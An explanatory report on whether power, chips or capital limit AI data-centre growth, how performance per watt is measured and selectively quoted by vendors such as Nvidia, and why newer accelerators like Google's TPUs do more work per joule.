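- Demand response: data centres would cut their draw when the grid is busiest. A study that Epoch AI cites found that cutting their yearly use by 0.25%, spread over about 85 hours, would free 76 GW of existing capacity.

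A rough calculation suggests that these sources are less ample than they look. If US buyers took 30% of the 200 GW of turbines, and planners could count on 80% of that at peak times, gas would provide 48 GW. Even if AI data centres got all of those turbines, adding 40 GW of solar would bring the total to only 88 GW. Epoch AI's case depends on demand response, or on manufacturers expanding production faster than planned. Epoch AI accepts that the 76 GW may be too optimistic and that nobody has tried demand response on anything like this scale. Google has agreed to use it in Indiana and Tennessee.

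Power supply can grow quickly when developers have a reason to build. In Texas, peak solar output rose from 4 GW in December 2020 to 29.8 GW in September 2025, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in*. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI* finds that the US is technically able to produce enough gas and build enough pipelines and power stations for AI, and that the main obstacles are institutional and regulatory. Money doesn't always remove those obstacles quickly, because a rich company can wait as long as a poor one for a permit or a grid connection.

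*AI energy use*, by Epoch AI, reports that the power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. This suggests that the best-funded companies have not hit a fixed limit on power. But the largest data centre at any given time belongs to whichever company has done best at getting power, so its growth reveals little about the other companies trying to get it.

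OpenAI's Stargate programme is a more mixed example. In April 2026, Epoch AI expected its US sites to exceed 9 GW by 2029, but only 0.3 GW was operating, with six more sites under construction. With three years left, much of the capacity would be unfinished in any case.

### Shortages of chips and memory

In early 2026, TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced AI chips, reported that cloud companies saw its chips, rather than power, as the bottleneck for AI. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors that when TSMC asked these companies about power, they said they had planned their supply five or six years earlier. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* quotes the exchange and attributes the chip shortage to TSMC's spending on new capacity, which hardly grew between 2021 and 2024.

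TSMC has since raised that spending to $41 billion in 2025 and a planned $52–56 billion in 2026. But a new factory takes two to three years to build, and Wei expected a large increase in capacity only in 2028 and 2029. Chip factories therefore take about as long to build as some of the power equipment that operators complain about.

Wei was repeating what customers had told him. They had a reason to say they had enough power, since admitting a shortage would not help them get more wafers from TSMC.

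Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, reached the same conclusion in March by modelling supply and demand. They wrote that the industry had passed through shortages of packaging and data-centre power and was now firmly in a "silicon shortage phase". The shortage was worst for N3, the TSMC manufacturing process that all the main accelerator families were moving to in 2026. They estimated that AI would use just under 60% of N3 output that year and 86% in 2027, and that TSMC would be unable to meet all demand for two years.

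They also calculated that moving a quarter of the N3 wafers meant for smartphones to AI would yield about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs. At the 2.5 kW per chip that Nvidia's figures imply, those GPUs would need about 1.75 GW, which is small next to the 30 GW that Epoch AI estimates for all AI chips sold by the end of 2025.

Memory was also in short supply, and an extra Rubin processor is no use without the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that goes beside it. HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary memory, and Chiam and colleagues expected the ratio to approach four with HBM4. Ordinary memory had also become so expensive that manufacturers earned at least as much from it as from HBM, so they had less reason to switch production to HBM.

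Packaging, the step that joins the processor and memory in one unit, was the tightest constraint in 2024 and 2025 but eased in the first half of 2026, according to TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*.

In March, the price of renting an Nvidia Hopper GPU at short notice was still rising, although the chip was almost two generations old. If only power had been scarce, operators would have had good reason to unplug their Hoppers and use the power for newer chips that do more computing per watt. Their reluctance to do so suggests that they couldn't get enough newer chips. This evidence is weak, because many halls built for Hoppers lack the liquid cooling that the newer racks need.

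Chiam and colleagues and Shan and colleagues both write for SemiAnalysis, which named silicon as the constraint in March and power in August. Both accounts can be right, because the March article covers the industry's total supply, while the August one covers a single company that may have secured more chips than it could power. The constraint may also have shifted from silicon to power between the two articles. Wallstreetcn's *The hottest chip research institution!* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis' founder compared the bottlenecks to a game of whack-a-mole and did not regard power as the ultimate constraint.

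By November, according to 极客慢生活, a buyer with money and patience could now get chips, though they were slow to arrive, and power was the harder problem. This is one columnist's impression from talking to people in the business, but it is more recent than the evidence for a silicon shortage.

The answer also depends on the country. In *AI's bottleneck is power*, ruima argues that the limit in the US is electricity, while in China it is that domestic chips do too little computing per watt. Epoch AI agrees that chips are the limit in China, which can build power stations faster than the US but has fewer and weaker AI chips.

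### Capital as a third limit

A company with access to both chips and power may still be unable to pay for them. Shanu Mathew, a portfolio manager at the investment bank Lazard, put the cost of a 1 GW data centre at $50 billion in Latitude Media's *Who benefits from the AI power bottleneck*, while Epoch AI uses $30 billion in a rough calculation. At those rates, a 100 MW site would cost $3–5 billion. An operator with $4 billion could build the whole site at the lower price. At the higher price it could afford only 80 MW, so capital would be the limit.

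By autumn 2026, some of the largest companies were showing financial strain. Amazon spent $77.3 billion on capital projects in the third quarter, more than double what it spent a year earlier (Wheatley, 2026, *Despite cloud boom, Amazon's stock falls on disappointing earnings and revenue miss*). Its free cash flow, the money left over after such spending, went from a surplus of $14.8 billion to a deficit of $42.4 billion in a year, Chittum reports. Amazon's shares fell about 7% after the results, and Alphabet's fell almost 13% after its own.

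Those falls had other causes, such as slower growth in Google's search business. But investors also wanted evidence that the AI boom could deliver "more than a massive bill", as Chittum puts it.

Amazon still kept its forecast of $220 billion in capital spending for 2026 and plans to spend more in 2027. Microsoft cut its forecast from $175 billion to $170 billion, which Wheatley took as one sign that spending might be peaking. But if the late deliveries Hood described also explain the cut, Microsoft had the money but could not buy enough capacity.

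Capital is more likely to be the binding constraint for companies that depend on borrowing. Parekh (2026) reports in *‘Pulling Out All the Stops’ in AI* that Oracle capped its AI financing in late October and that investors welcomed the move. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026) describes a widening gap between the big spenders, some of which must raise more outside money to cover infrastructure costs.

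A shortage of capital is harder to see than a shortage of chips or power because companies respond to it by placing fewer orders, which leaves no idle chips in warehouses or empty data center halls.

### Commercial interests in the power shortage

Nvidia gains when buyers believe that power matters most. If a customer's power is fixed and its revenue depends on how much work it gets from each watt, an expensive chip can be worth its price. Shan and colleagues report that Huang made this argument at the Computex trade show in 2026, saying that "throughput per watt is revenue" and that it made no sense to choose the wrong architecture because its chips were cheaper. Nvidia repeated at Hot Chips that data centres are now power limited.

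A real power shortage could also hurt Nvidia, because customers without the power to run more chips would eventually buy fewer. Nvidia benefits most when customers choose chips by performance per watt but still have enough power to add more. Its MaxLPS software, which is meant to fit more GPUs into the same site, helps with both.

Other companies have mixed motives for blaming power. In Latitude Media's discussion, Mathew and the host, Shayle Kann, agree that the power shortage is real. But they point out that when a cloud company blames power for slow growth, it also reassures investors that demand isn't the problem. Talk of scarcity also encourages developers to build more, and if they build too much, the cloud companies can rent the surplus cheaply. Makers of electrical equipment benefit more directly, through longer backlogs and higher prices.

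Spending is better evidence than talk that companies expect power to be scarce. Mathew describes cloud companies paying deposits on turbines and switchgear they might never use, because losing a deposit costs far less than leaving a data centre without power. They would have little reason to do this if they thought power would be easy to get.

### The likely limit at each level

| | Over the next year | Until about 2030 |
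|---|---|---|
| One site | Power, once the site is full | Power, unless the operator can add generation or a larger connection |
| One company | Powered buildings for OpenAI and probably Microsoft; capital for some heavy borrowers | Capital and speed of construction, with power as a higher cost |
| Whole industry | Advanced chips and memory, by a narrow margin | Chips until about 2028; after that, power is the likeliest limit in the US |

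The conclusion that power is the binding constraint is firmest for a single site. A site already using all its power can't add chips without getting more, and its substation will outlast several generations of hardware. A new site, however, may have spare power while it waits for hardware to arrive.

The evidence about companies is mostly what executives say, and it covers only a few firms. But OpenAI's 20-year lease on the Ohio campus suggests that the largest buyers would rather secure power early than rely on finding it later.

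The judgement that chip supply will limit the industry as a whole over the next year is the least certain. It rests on TSMC's inability to add much capacity before 2028 and on forecasts that are now nine months old. Epoch AI's 30 GW figure can't show whether chips or power is the constraint, because it is based on chip sales and counts any chips still in storage as if they were running. If several large companies reported having chips they couldn't plug in, as Nadella did in 2025, that would suggest the constraint is power instead.

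## What performance per watt measures

A company short of power wants as much work as possible from each megawatt. But sellers and researchers count work in different ways, such as arithmetic operations, tokens, finished jobs or correct answers. The power they divide it by also varies, from what the chip alone uses to what the whole site uses. A chip can therefore rank first by one measure and second by another.

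### Tokens per second per megawatt

Sellers often quote inference efficiency in tokens per second per megawatt. Since a watt is a joule per second, the seconds cancel:

(tokens / second) / (joules / second) = tokens / joule

A megawatt is a million joules per second, so

1,000,000 tokens per second / 1,000,000 joules per second = 1 token per joule

One million tokens per second per megawatt is therefore the same as one token per joule.

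*NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports a test in which 32 Rubin GPUs running Kimi K3, a large open model, produced 41,414 tokens per second at an "operating power" of 100.89 kW. That is about 410,000 tokens per second per megawatt, or 0.41 tokens per joule, so each token took about 2.4 joules. The result is provisional until MLCommons, the industry consortium behind the MLPerf benchmarks, verifies it.

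The seconds cancel only if the numerator is measured per second. Accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly, is not, so accuracy per watt and accuracy per joule are different measures.

### Counting operations or tokens

The easiest measure to calculate is peak operations per second per rated watt, because both figures are on the datasheet. The result depends heavily on how many bits each number uses. Ironwood's peak is 2,307 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 4,614 trillion with 8-bit numbers, so it scores twice as high with the shorter format.

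This measure also assumes that the arithmetic units are always busy. During decode they mostly wait for memory, and Patel and Singh note that general-purpose accelerators then reach only a fraction of their peak. According to IEEE Spectrum, the MLPerf consortium decided that machine learning was too diverse to reduce to a figure like tera-operations per watt. Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Epoch AI, 2026) compares inference hardware by memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic speed.

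Measured operations per watt uses readings from a real job instead of the two datasheet numbers, so idle arithmetic units lower the score. It does not show whether the operations were necessary. If engineers redesign a model to need half as many operations per token, and the chip still does as many operations per joule, the chip's score stays the same even though users get twice as many tokens from the same energy.

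Tokens per joule reflects that gain, and tokens are closer to what an operator sells. But a small model uses far less energy per token than a large one, and serving many users in one batch yields more tokens per joule than serving a few. A tokens-per-joule figure therefore means little without the model, the prompt length and the interactivity.

Performance per watt also leaves out the quality of the answers. *MLPerf Power* (Tschand, Rajan and colleagues, 2024) found that storing a model's numbers in fewer bits could raise energy efficiency by up to 70% while still meeting the benchmark's accuracy target. Without such a target, an operator could keep using fewer bits to raise tokens per joule, even as the answers got worse.

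Work per joule also doesn't account for how long a job takes. In training results for Llama 2 70B that Tschand and colleagues studied, using 64 times as many accelerators cut the time by 93% but took 3.8 times as much energy. Work per joule fell to about a quarter, but most companies would accept that to have a model in a day instead of two weeks.

### Goodput and average power

Some of a system's work is wasted. A training job that fails has to go back to its last saved state and repeat everything since then. At each step of a synchronous job, the other chips use power while they wait for the slowest one.

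*New Computer Evaluation Metrics for a Changing World* (Vahdat, Ma and Patterson, 2024) proposes counting only the throughput that remains after these losses. This is called goodput, a term from networking for the data a network actually delivers. If a system spends 10% of its time recovering from failures, its goodput is 90% of its normal throughput. Jouppi and colleagues report that Google's goodput was 97% for Gemini 1.0 and 93% for Gemini 2.5, which it trained at a larger scale.

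Vahdat and colleagues also argue that designers should pay more attention to average power. A planner can install more servers than the site could power at their full ratings, and slow them down on the rare occasions when their total draw gets too high. The number of servers the site can hold then depends more on average power than on rated power, so a chip that draws less on average leaves power for others.

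AI training and bulk inference are reportedly much easier to slow down than services with users waiting. Training racks might need slowing more often because they tend to reach peak power at the same time, but a slightly longer training run usually does little harm.

Vahdat and colleagues compared two Google chips in five ways to show how much the choice of measure matters. Total cost of ownership (TCO) here means the chip's purchase price plus the cost of housing, powering and running it.

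| Measure | TPU v4 relative to TPU v3 |
|---|---|
| Peak performance per dollar of purchase price | 1.9 |
| Benchmark performance per dollar of TCO | 3.2 |
| Goodput per dollar of TCO | 2.5 |
| Goodput per watt of data-centre power | 6.0 |
| Goodput per tonne of operating emissions | 25.9 |

This hypothetical example combines published speeds with assumed prices, running costs and reliability, and its two largest numbers come from comparisons that favor TPU v4. For the 6.0, the planner installs extra TPU v4s because they aren't expected to all draw peak power at once, but plans the TPU v3 site in the standard way. For the 25.9, the TPU v4s also get cleaner electricity. TPU v4 was 2.1 times as fast as TPU v3 on production models, and most of the difference between 2.1 and 25.9 comes from how and where the operator installs the chips.

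Google also still uses the older kind of measure. Jouppi and colleagues cite the advice to use average power and goodput, but acknowledge that their own chart of TPU efficiency shows peak performance per rated watt.

### Emissions from manufacture

Performance per watt covers only the power a chip uses while running. Schneider, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware*, studied five TPUs from the extraction of raw materials to disposal, and published the first estimate of the emissions from manufacturing an AI accelerator. Google uses this method to calculate compute carbon intensity (CCI), the greenhouse gas emitted for each operation a chip performs in use:

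total CCI = operational CCI + embodied CCI

operational CCI = emissions per unit of electricity / measured performance per watt

Embodied CCI is the emissions from making and transporting the hardware and building the data centre, divided by the number of operations the chip performs in a six-year life. A new chip could use less electricity per operation and still have a higher total CCI if manufacturing it caused enough extra emissions.

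*AI infrastructure efficiency* (Huang and Patterson, 2026) puts embodied emissions at 23% of Ironwood's total when Google is credited for the carbon-free energy it buys. Without that credit, operating emissions are much higher and the embodied share drops to 8%.

CCI also gives a quick estimate of a job's emissions. Training GPT-3 took about 3.14 × 10²³ operations, and TPU v5p emits 265 grams per 10¹⁸ operations, so training it on that chip would emit about 83 tonnes. Jouppi and colleagues make the same calculation but misprint the result as 83 million tonnes. For the original training run, Patel and Singh cite an estimate of 552 tonnes.

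The formula can be used to check Google's efficiency chart, in which peak performance per rated watt rose 5.6-fold from TPU v5p to Ironwood. Between the same two chips, operational CCI without the clean-energy credit fell from 712 to 195 grams per 10¹⁸ operations. Huang and Patterson assumed the same emissions per unit of electricity for both chips, so measured performance per watt must have risen about 3.7-fold. The chart's figure is higher because it uses Ironwood's 8-bit speed, while TPU v5p runs no faster on 8-bit numbers than on 16-bit ones. Using 16-bit speeds for both gives a gain of only 2.8-fold, so datasheet figures can either overstate or understate the measured gain.

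CCI is a poor guide for an operator short of power, because cleaner electricity lowers it without freeing any power for another chip. It also depends on how heavily the chips are used. Between October 2024 and January 2026, the CCI of Google's TPU v5e fell by 43% as average utilisation rose by 72%. Doing 72% more work with the same emissions would lower emissions per operation by 42%, so higher utilisation could account for almost all of the improvement.

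### Intelligence per watt

In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) measured correct answers instead of operations or tokens, to find out how many of the questions people now send to data centres could go to small models on personal computers. They tested more than 20 models, each using at most 20 billion parameters per token, on hardware that included Apple's M4 Max and Nvidia's data-centre GPUs.

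The test used over a million questions, about half of them real ChatGPT prompts and most of the rest reasoning problems. For problems with a known solution, an answer counted as correct if it matched the solution. For chat prompts, an answer counted as correct if a language model judged it at least as good as one from Qwen3-235B, a much larger model.

Intelligence per watt is average accuracy divided by average power, so it doesn't account for time. Two computers that each draw 200 watts and answer 70% of questions correctly get the same score, even if one takes five seconds per answer and the other takes fifty. The researchers therefore also report accuracy per joule, which divides accuracy by the energy used for each question.

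The best local model and hardware of 2023, Mixtral-8x7B on an Nvidia workstation card, answered 23.2% of the questions correctly. The best of 2025, GPT-OSS-120B on an M4 Max, answered 71.3%.

| | Accuracy per watt | Accuracy per joule |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from better models | 3.1 times | 3.1 times |
| Gain from better hardware | 1.7 times | 5.9 times |
| Total gain | 5.3 times | 18 times |

The published scores imply that average power fell from about 293 watts to 171, which accounts for the whole hardware gain per watt. Most of the hardware gain per joule came from finishing sooner, which accuracy per watt does not measure.

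The small local models could together answer 88.7% of questions correctly if each question went to the model best suited to it. In a simulation, the researchers split questions between small models on the M4 Max and Qwen3-235B on a data-centre GPU. Software that picked the right destination 80% of the time cut energy use by 64% compared with sending every question to the large model.

These results are less informative about data centres, because the researchers counted only the accelerator's power and compared chips running one question at a time. Under those conditions, Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell GPU, delivered 1.6 to 2.3 times the accuracy per joule of the M4 Max. But in a separate test, serving 64 questions at once raised accuracy per joule on data-centre chips 11- to 20-fold, so the B200's advantage in ordinary use would be much larger.

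### Chip, rack or site power

The choice of power figure can matter as much as how work is counted. Measured chip power is more realistic than the chip's power rating, but it leaves out the hosts and network, which rack power includes. All-in site power also includes cooling and electrical losses, and it determines how much work a full site can do.

Two hypothetical chips run the same model. Chip A produces 1,200 tokens per second and chip B produces 660. Each needs 500 watts for its share of the host, network and other rack equipment, and both sites have a PUE of 1.25. For simplicity, neither operator keeps power in reserve.

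| Power counted | Chip A | Chip B | A's tokens per joule | B's tokens per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated chip power | 1,200 W | 600 W | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Measured chip power | 1,100 W | 500 W | 1.09 | 1.32 |
| Rack power per chip | 1,600 W | 1,000 W | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| All-in site power per chip | 2,000 W | 1,250 W | 0.60 | 0.53 |

Chip B has 21% higher performance per watt than chip A by measured chip power, but A's is 14% higher by rack or site power. B produces fewer tokens per second, so its 500 watts of surrounding equipment adds more energy per token. A 100 MW site could produce 60 million tokens per second with A and 52.8 million with B.

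B's designers might still prefer to quote chip power, which is reasonable for comparing the chips alone. An operator should use the all-in figure, or the closest one available.

### MLPerf Power

MLPerf Power is the MLCommons method for measuring whole systems. It divides samples per second by watts, which gives samples per joule, and averages the power over at least 60 seconds while the job runs. Submitters measure inference servers with a certified power analyser. Large training clusters have too many machines for that, so submitters use the machines' built-in sensors and may estimate the power of network switches.

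Tschand and colleagues reject rated power as a substitute for these readings because it often greatly overstates what a system draws. They also leave out power usage effectiveness (PUE), which describes the building and is hard to verify.

The method counts an air-cooled server's fans toward its power but leaves out the pumps and chillers that serve a liquid-cooled rack from outside. A liquid-cooled system can therefore appear more efficient than an air-cooled one partly because the total excludes some of the power used to cool it.

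Few companies now submit power measurements to MLPerf. In the April 2023 inference round, nearly half of the 25 organisations measured power (MLCommons, 2023). The September 2025 round had only two power submissions, and Lenovo's was the only one for a data-centre system (insideHPC, *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results*, 2025). Power results for training were always scarce, making up only 12 of the 1,841 measurements that Tschand and colleagues collected. Large liquid-cooled racks may be harder to measure, and because submitting power results is voluntary, a company can leave out a poor one.

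A newer MLCommons benchmark, MLPerf Endpoints, may partly fill the gap. MLCommons (2026) introduced it in March with throughput, interactivity and response times as the main measurements. The November results that Koparkar cites also include operating power, although she doesn't define it in her post.

### Nvidia's claim that the measure "can't be gamed"

A seller has many honest ways to choose a flattering number for performance per watt. Nvidia's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* says that the metric "can't be gamed" and that a company can earn a good score only with results from real use. This is partly true, because a company can't easily fake a power reading under outside review, and MLPerf Endpoints checks that AI agents still complete their tasks correctly.

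Koparkar's comparison of Rubin with the older GB300 shows how much depends on the power figure. Nvidia's headline is that Rubin delivers more than 10 times the throughput per watt on Kimi K3. The same two test runs support three different ratios:

| Comparison | Rubin relative to GB300 |
|---|---|
| Tokens per second per GPU | 28 times |
| Per rated watt (1.8 kW and 1.4 kW) | 22 times |
| Per watt of operating power | 11 times |

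Nvidia used the lowest of the three power figures, which isn't the one that would help it most here. Still, the operating power works out to 3.15 kW for each Rubin GPU, well above that chip's rating, and 1.25 kW for each GB300, below its rating. The two figures may therefore not cover the same equipment.

The result also depends on the required speed. Nvidia set a minimum of 50 tokens per second per user. The Rubin run reached 50.4 and served 1,024 requests at once, while the GB300 run reached 56.2 and served 48. With a minimum of 51, this Rubin run would not qualify. The wait for the first token was about twice as long on Rubin, although Koparkar says the comparison is at the same response speed. For the slowest tenth of requests, the wait was at least 4.7 seconds on Rubin and 2.3 on the GB300.

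MLCommons limits one kind of exaggeration by plotting results only for settings that a company has tested, without drawing a curve between them. The company can still quote whichever of those settings suits it.

A seller can also choose the test. Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* reports that Rubin does up to 30 times as much work per megawatt as the GB300. Nvidia measured this itself, using recorded coding sessions.

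Results also change with software. Nvidia reports that GB300 systems produced up to 2.7 times as many tokens within the same power after six months of software improvements. On another model, DeepSeek V4, performance per watt rose up to fivefold in a month. A company that compares results from its latest software with a rival's older results can therefore show a large advantage even if the chips are equally efficient.

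The page that says the measure can't be gamed also says that "any single number only tells part of the story", and Nvidia recommends whole curves of throughput against interactivity instead. Even with a curve, someone still has to choose which model to run and which power figure to use. Vahdat and colleagues object more generally that because benchmark results affect sales, engineers start working to raise benchmark scores in ways that don't necessarily help real programs.

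Performance per watt is much harder to game if someone other than the seller sets the model, the accuracy, the response times and the equipment whose power is counted, and then checks the results.

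## Why newer chips do more per joule, and how fast they improve

A new accelerator nearly always does more work per joule than the one it replaces. Chip designers get this gain from smaller transistors, numbers stored in fewer bits, less movement of data, specialised circuits and faster networks, and programmers add to it with better software. Past rates of improvement may not last, because some of these sources can keep yielding gains for years but others work only once or twice.

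### Smaller transistors

A transistor uses roughly *C* × *V*² of energy each time it switches, where *C* is its capacitance and *V* its voltage. Until the mid-2000s, manufacturers reduced both as they made transistors smaller. Engineers call this Dennard scaling, after Robert Dennard of IBM. If a new process shrank every dimension by 30%, *C* and *V* each fell to about 70% of their old values, so the energy per switch fell to 0.7 × 0.7², or 34%. Twice as many transistors fitted in the same area and each could switch about 1.4 times as fast, but the area drew no more power.

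Voltage then almost stopped falling, because at very low voltages a transistor leaks too much current when it is off. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues, 2026) notes that capacitance still shrinks with each new process, so switching energy still falls. But making transistors 30% smaller in each dimension now reduces switching energy only to about 70% of its previous level. With twice as many transistors in the same area, power rises by about 40% even at the same clock speed. This helps explain why rated chip power doubled from 700 watts for the H100 to 1,400 for the GB300, although newer packages also hold more silicon.

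Mamaluy and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories and the University of Tennessee compare the energy of a single switch with that of a whole computation. A picojoule (pJ) is a trillionth of a joule.

| Event | Energy |
|---|---|
| Lowest practical energy for a reliable switch | 0.0000004 pJ |
| One switch of an advanced transistor | 0.00003–0.00005 pJ |
| One digital multiplication and addition, logic only | 0.1–5 pJ |
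| One operation on a GPU or TPU, whole system | 10–100 pJ |

A transistor today uses about 100 times the practical minimum energy, so there is physical room for improvement. But one multiplication and addition takes thousands of switches and the wiring between them. Mamaluy and colleagues therefore argue that better transistors alone can't reach their goal of 0.001 to 0.1 pJ per operation, and that designers should consider analogue circuits that do the same job with a few charge transfers.

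Their whole-system range looks too high for an AI chip working at full speed. Rahman (2024), in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, puts the H100's peak at 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per second per watt, or about 0.7 pJ per operation. Even doubling that to cover the rest of the site gives only 1.4 pJ. The higher range may come from systems that do more precise arithmetic or spend much of their time waiting for data.

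### Narrower number formats

A chip uses less energy to multiply short numbers than long ones. Multiplying two *n*-bit numbers takes about *n*² one-bit products, so halving the number of bits cuts the number of products to about a quarter.

AI chips mostly use floating-point numbers, which work like scientific notation. Some bits hold the digits and others hold an exponent that sets the scale. In BF16, the 16-bit format Google introduced with TPU v2, 8 bits hold the exponent and 7 hold the digits. The older standard 16-bit format uses 5 and 10 bits. Google chose the larger exponent because it found that neural networks need a wide range of values more than precision, according to Jouppi and colleagues.

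BF16 stores a 7-bit fraction and leaves the leading 1 unwritten, so multiplying two BF16 numbers means multiplying two 8-bit significands, which takes 64 one-bit products. An 8-bit format with a 3-bit fraction multiplies 4-bit significands, which takes 16. The exponents and additions don't shrink as much, and Ironwood's peak speed only doubles when it goes from 16 bits to 8. Going from 16 bits to 8 also halves the data the chip has to fetch, which matters more in decode.

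Short number formats are harder to use in large models. Patel and Singh report that in models above roughly 6.7 billion parameters, a few of the values passed between layers are often about 100 times larger than the rest. An 8-bit integer has 256 levels. If those levels cover −100 to 100, they are about 0.8 apart, and the ordinary values between −1 and 1 must share three of them. Engineers either keep the outliers in 16 bits or rescale the numbers to move some of the spread into the weights.

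Weights are easier to shorten, and some methods reduce them to three or four bits with little loss of accuracy. If only the weights are short, the chip typically expands them before multiplying, so it saves energy on memory but not on arithmetic. Nvidia's Blackwell can save energy on both because its circuits work directly on a 4-bit format called NVFP4.

Each halving of the number of bits per value brings a one-time gain. Going from 16 bits to 4 took two halvings, and two more would reach the minimum of one bit.

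### Moving less data

Fetching a number from memory can take far more energy than doing arithmetic with it. Patel and Singh estimate that one 64-bit access to off-chip memory takes 1,300 to 2,600 pJ, or about 20 to 41 pJ per bit, compared with a few picojoules for an operation on the chip. These figures are typical of a manufacturing process from around 2008 and don't apply to the memory in a current accelerator. At 20 pJ per bit, reading memory at Rubin's full 19.2 terabytes per second would take 3.1 kW, more than MUFG's 2.3 kW rating for the entire chip. Rubin's HBM must therefore use less than 15 pJ per bit, and probably much less.

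Memory still uses most of the energy when few users share a chip. This example assumes 5 pJ per bit for HBM and 0.7 pJ per arithmetic operation, and applies them to Llama 3 70B with about 4,000 tokens of context per user. It leaves out idle power and communication between chips.

| | Reading weights | Reading the KV cache | Arithmetic | Total per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 user | 5.60 J | 0.05 J | 0.10 J | 5.75 J |
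| 32 users | 0.18 J | 0.05 J | 0.10 J | 0.33 J |
| 32 users, 8-bit weights | 0.09 J | 0.05 J | 0.10 J | 0.24 J |

Batching saves far more energy here than shorter weights do, but it can't reduce the energy of reading each user's own cache. Model designers can reduce that energy by making the cache smaller. Llama 2 7B needs a 2.1 GB cache for about 4,000 tokens, while the slightly larger Llama 3 8B needs 0.54 GB because groups of its attention heads share the same keys and values. A later method from DeepSeek compresses the keys and values together, which Patel and Singh say makes the cache about ten times smaller than in the original design.

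Chip designers can also keep more data on the chip, in a fast memory called SRAM. But SRAM has shrunk more slowly than the circuits that do arithmetic. Between TPU v2 and Ironwood, Google increased the main on-chip memory fourfold, from 32 to 128 megabytes, while peak speed rose a hundredfold.

### Specialised circuits

A general-purpose processor uses much of its energy to fetch instructions, decode them and move numbers to and from its registers. An accelerator avoids most of this work by doing thousands of multiplications for each instruction.

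Google's matrix units are systolic arrays, grids in which numbers pass from each multiplier to its neighbour. In a 128 by 128 grid, a number entering at one edge takes part in 128 multiplications as it crosses, so the chip reads it once rather than 128 times. Ironwood's grids are 256 by 256 for 16-bit numbers, which doubles this reuse. Google says its first TPU, announced in 2016, did 30 times as much inference per watt as GPUs of the time and 80 times as much as CPUs.

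A gain that large is hard to repeat, because designers can remove the overhead of a general-purpose chip only once. Fuchs and Wentzlaff argued in 2019 that after a couple of generations, most of an accelerator's improvement comes from better manufacturing, a limit they called the accelerator wall. Jouppi and colleagues say TPUs have passed it, citing a 3,600-fold rise in the speed of Google's largest systems. But much of that rise came from using more chips and more power, so it is weak evidence against a limit on chip design.

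Specialising too narrowly is also risky, because models can change while a chip is in development. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, did not exist when Google designed TPU v2, and it now accounts for 74% of the work on Google's training TPUs. The chips still suited Transformers because these also rely on multiplying large tables of numbers. Google had included a small separate unit, which uses about 5% of the power, for recommendation systems, and later also used it to handle communication between chips for Transformers.

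### Larger fast networks

Many large models are too big for one chip, and how an operator spreads them over several chips affects how much energy each token takes. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many separate blocks of weights, called experts, and each token uses only a few of them. This saves arithmetic, but each expert then processes only a small share of the tokens in a batch.

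Suppose a layer has 256 experts, each token uses 8 of them, and each GPU serves 64 users.

| | 8 GPUs | 64 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Users in total | 512 | 4,096 |
| Experts stored on each GPU | 32 | 4 |
| Tokens per expert at each step | 16 | 128 |

With 64 GPUs, each weight the system fetches serves eight times as many tokens, so reading experts takes an eighth as much energy per token. But tokens now have to travel to whichever GPU holds the right expert and back at every layer. A slow network would leave the GPUs waiting, so Nvidia connects all 72 GPUs in a rack with its fast NVLink network.

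SemiWiki, summarising tests by SemiAnalysis, attributes much of the advantage of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks to this spreading of experts across many GPUs. The benefit shrinks when each user needs very high speed, because the batches are so small that eight GPUs can handle them. SemiAnalysis found that the GB300 using 4-bit numbers had up to 100 times the throughput of an H100 system. The advantage was up to 65 times when both used 8-bit numbers, so the shorter format accounts for only a factor of about 1.5.

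Once each expert has enough tokens to keep the arithmetic units busy, a larger network saves little more energy. Network links are also improving slowly. Each TPU v2 had four links of 62 gigabytes per second, and each Ironwood has six of 100, a 2.4-fold increase in total bandwidth. Rated power per chip rose 3.4-fold over the same period, so chips now have less network bandwidth per watt than in 2017.

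### Software

Software can raise work per joule without any change to the chip. One common method is fusion, in which a compiler combines several steps so that the chip doesn't have to write each intermediate result to HBM and read it back. Better scheduling also reduces the time chips spend drawing power while they wait.

According to The Decoder, Nvidia reports a 2.7-fold gain in six months for the GB300 running DeepSeek-R1, in a test that simulates requests arriving at a server. A gain this large suggests that the first version of the software left much of the chip's capacity unused.

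Better code can speed up a program only until it reaches the limit set by the chip's memory and arithmetic units. A program running at 20% of that limit can become up to five times as fast, while one at 60% can become at most 1.7 times as fast. The largest improvements therefore tend to come early in a chip's life, and a comparison made at launch can underrate the newer chip.

### Google's TPUs from 2017 to 2025

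The table shows the combined effect of these sources over five generations of Google's training TPUs. The figures are from Jouppi and colleagues and cover whole pods, the groups of TPUs that Google joins with its own fast network. All values except the number of chips are relative to TPU v2, and the last column is calculated from their figures.

| Generation | Chips per pod | Peak pod speed | Rated pod power | Peak speed per rated watt | Memory bandwidth per rated watt |
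|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v2 (2017) | 256 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TPU v3 (2018) | 1,024 | 10 | 5.6 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| TPU v4 (2021) | 4,096 | 100 | 20 | 4.9 | 1.4 |
| TPU v5p (2023) | 8,960 | 350 | 67 | 5.2 | 2.1 |
| Ironwood (2025) | 9,216 | 3,600 | 123 | 29.3 | 3.1 |

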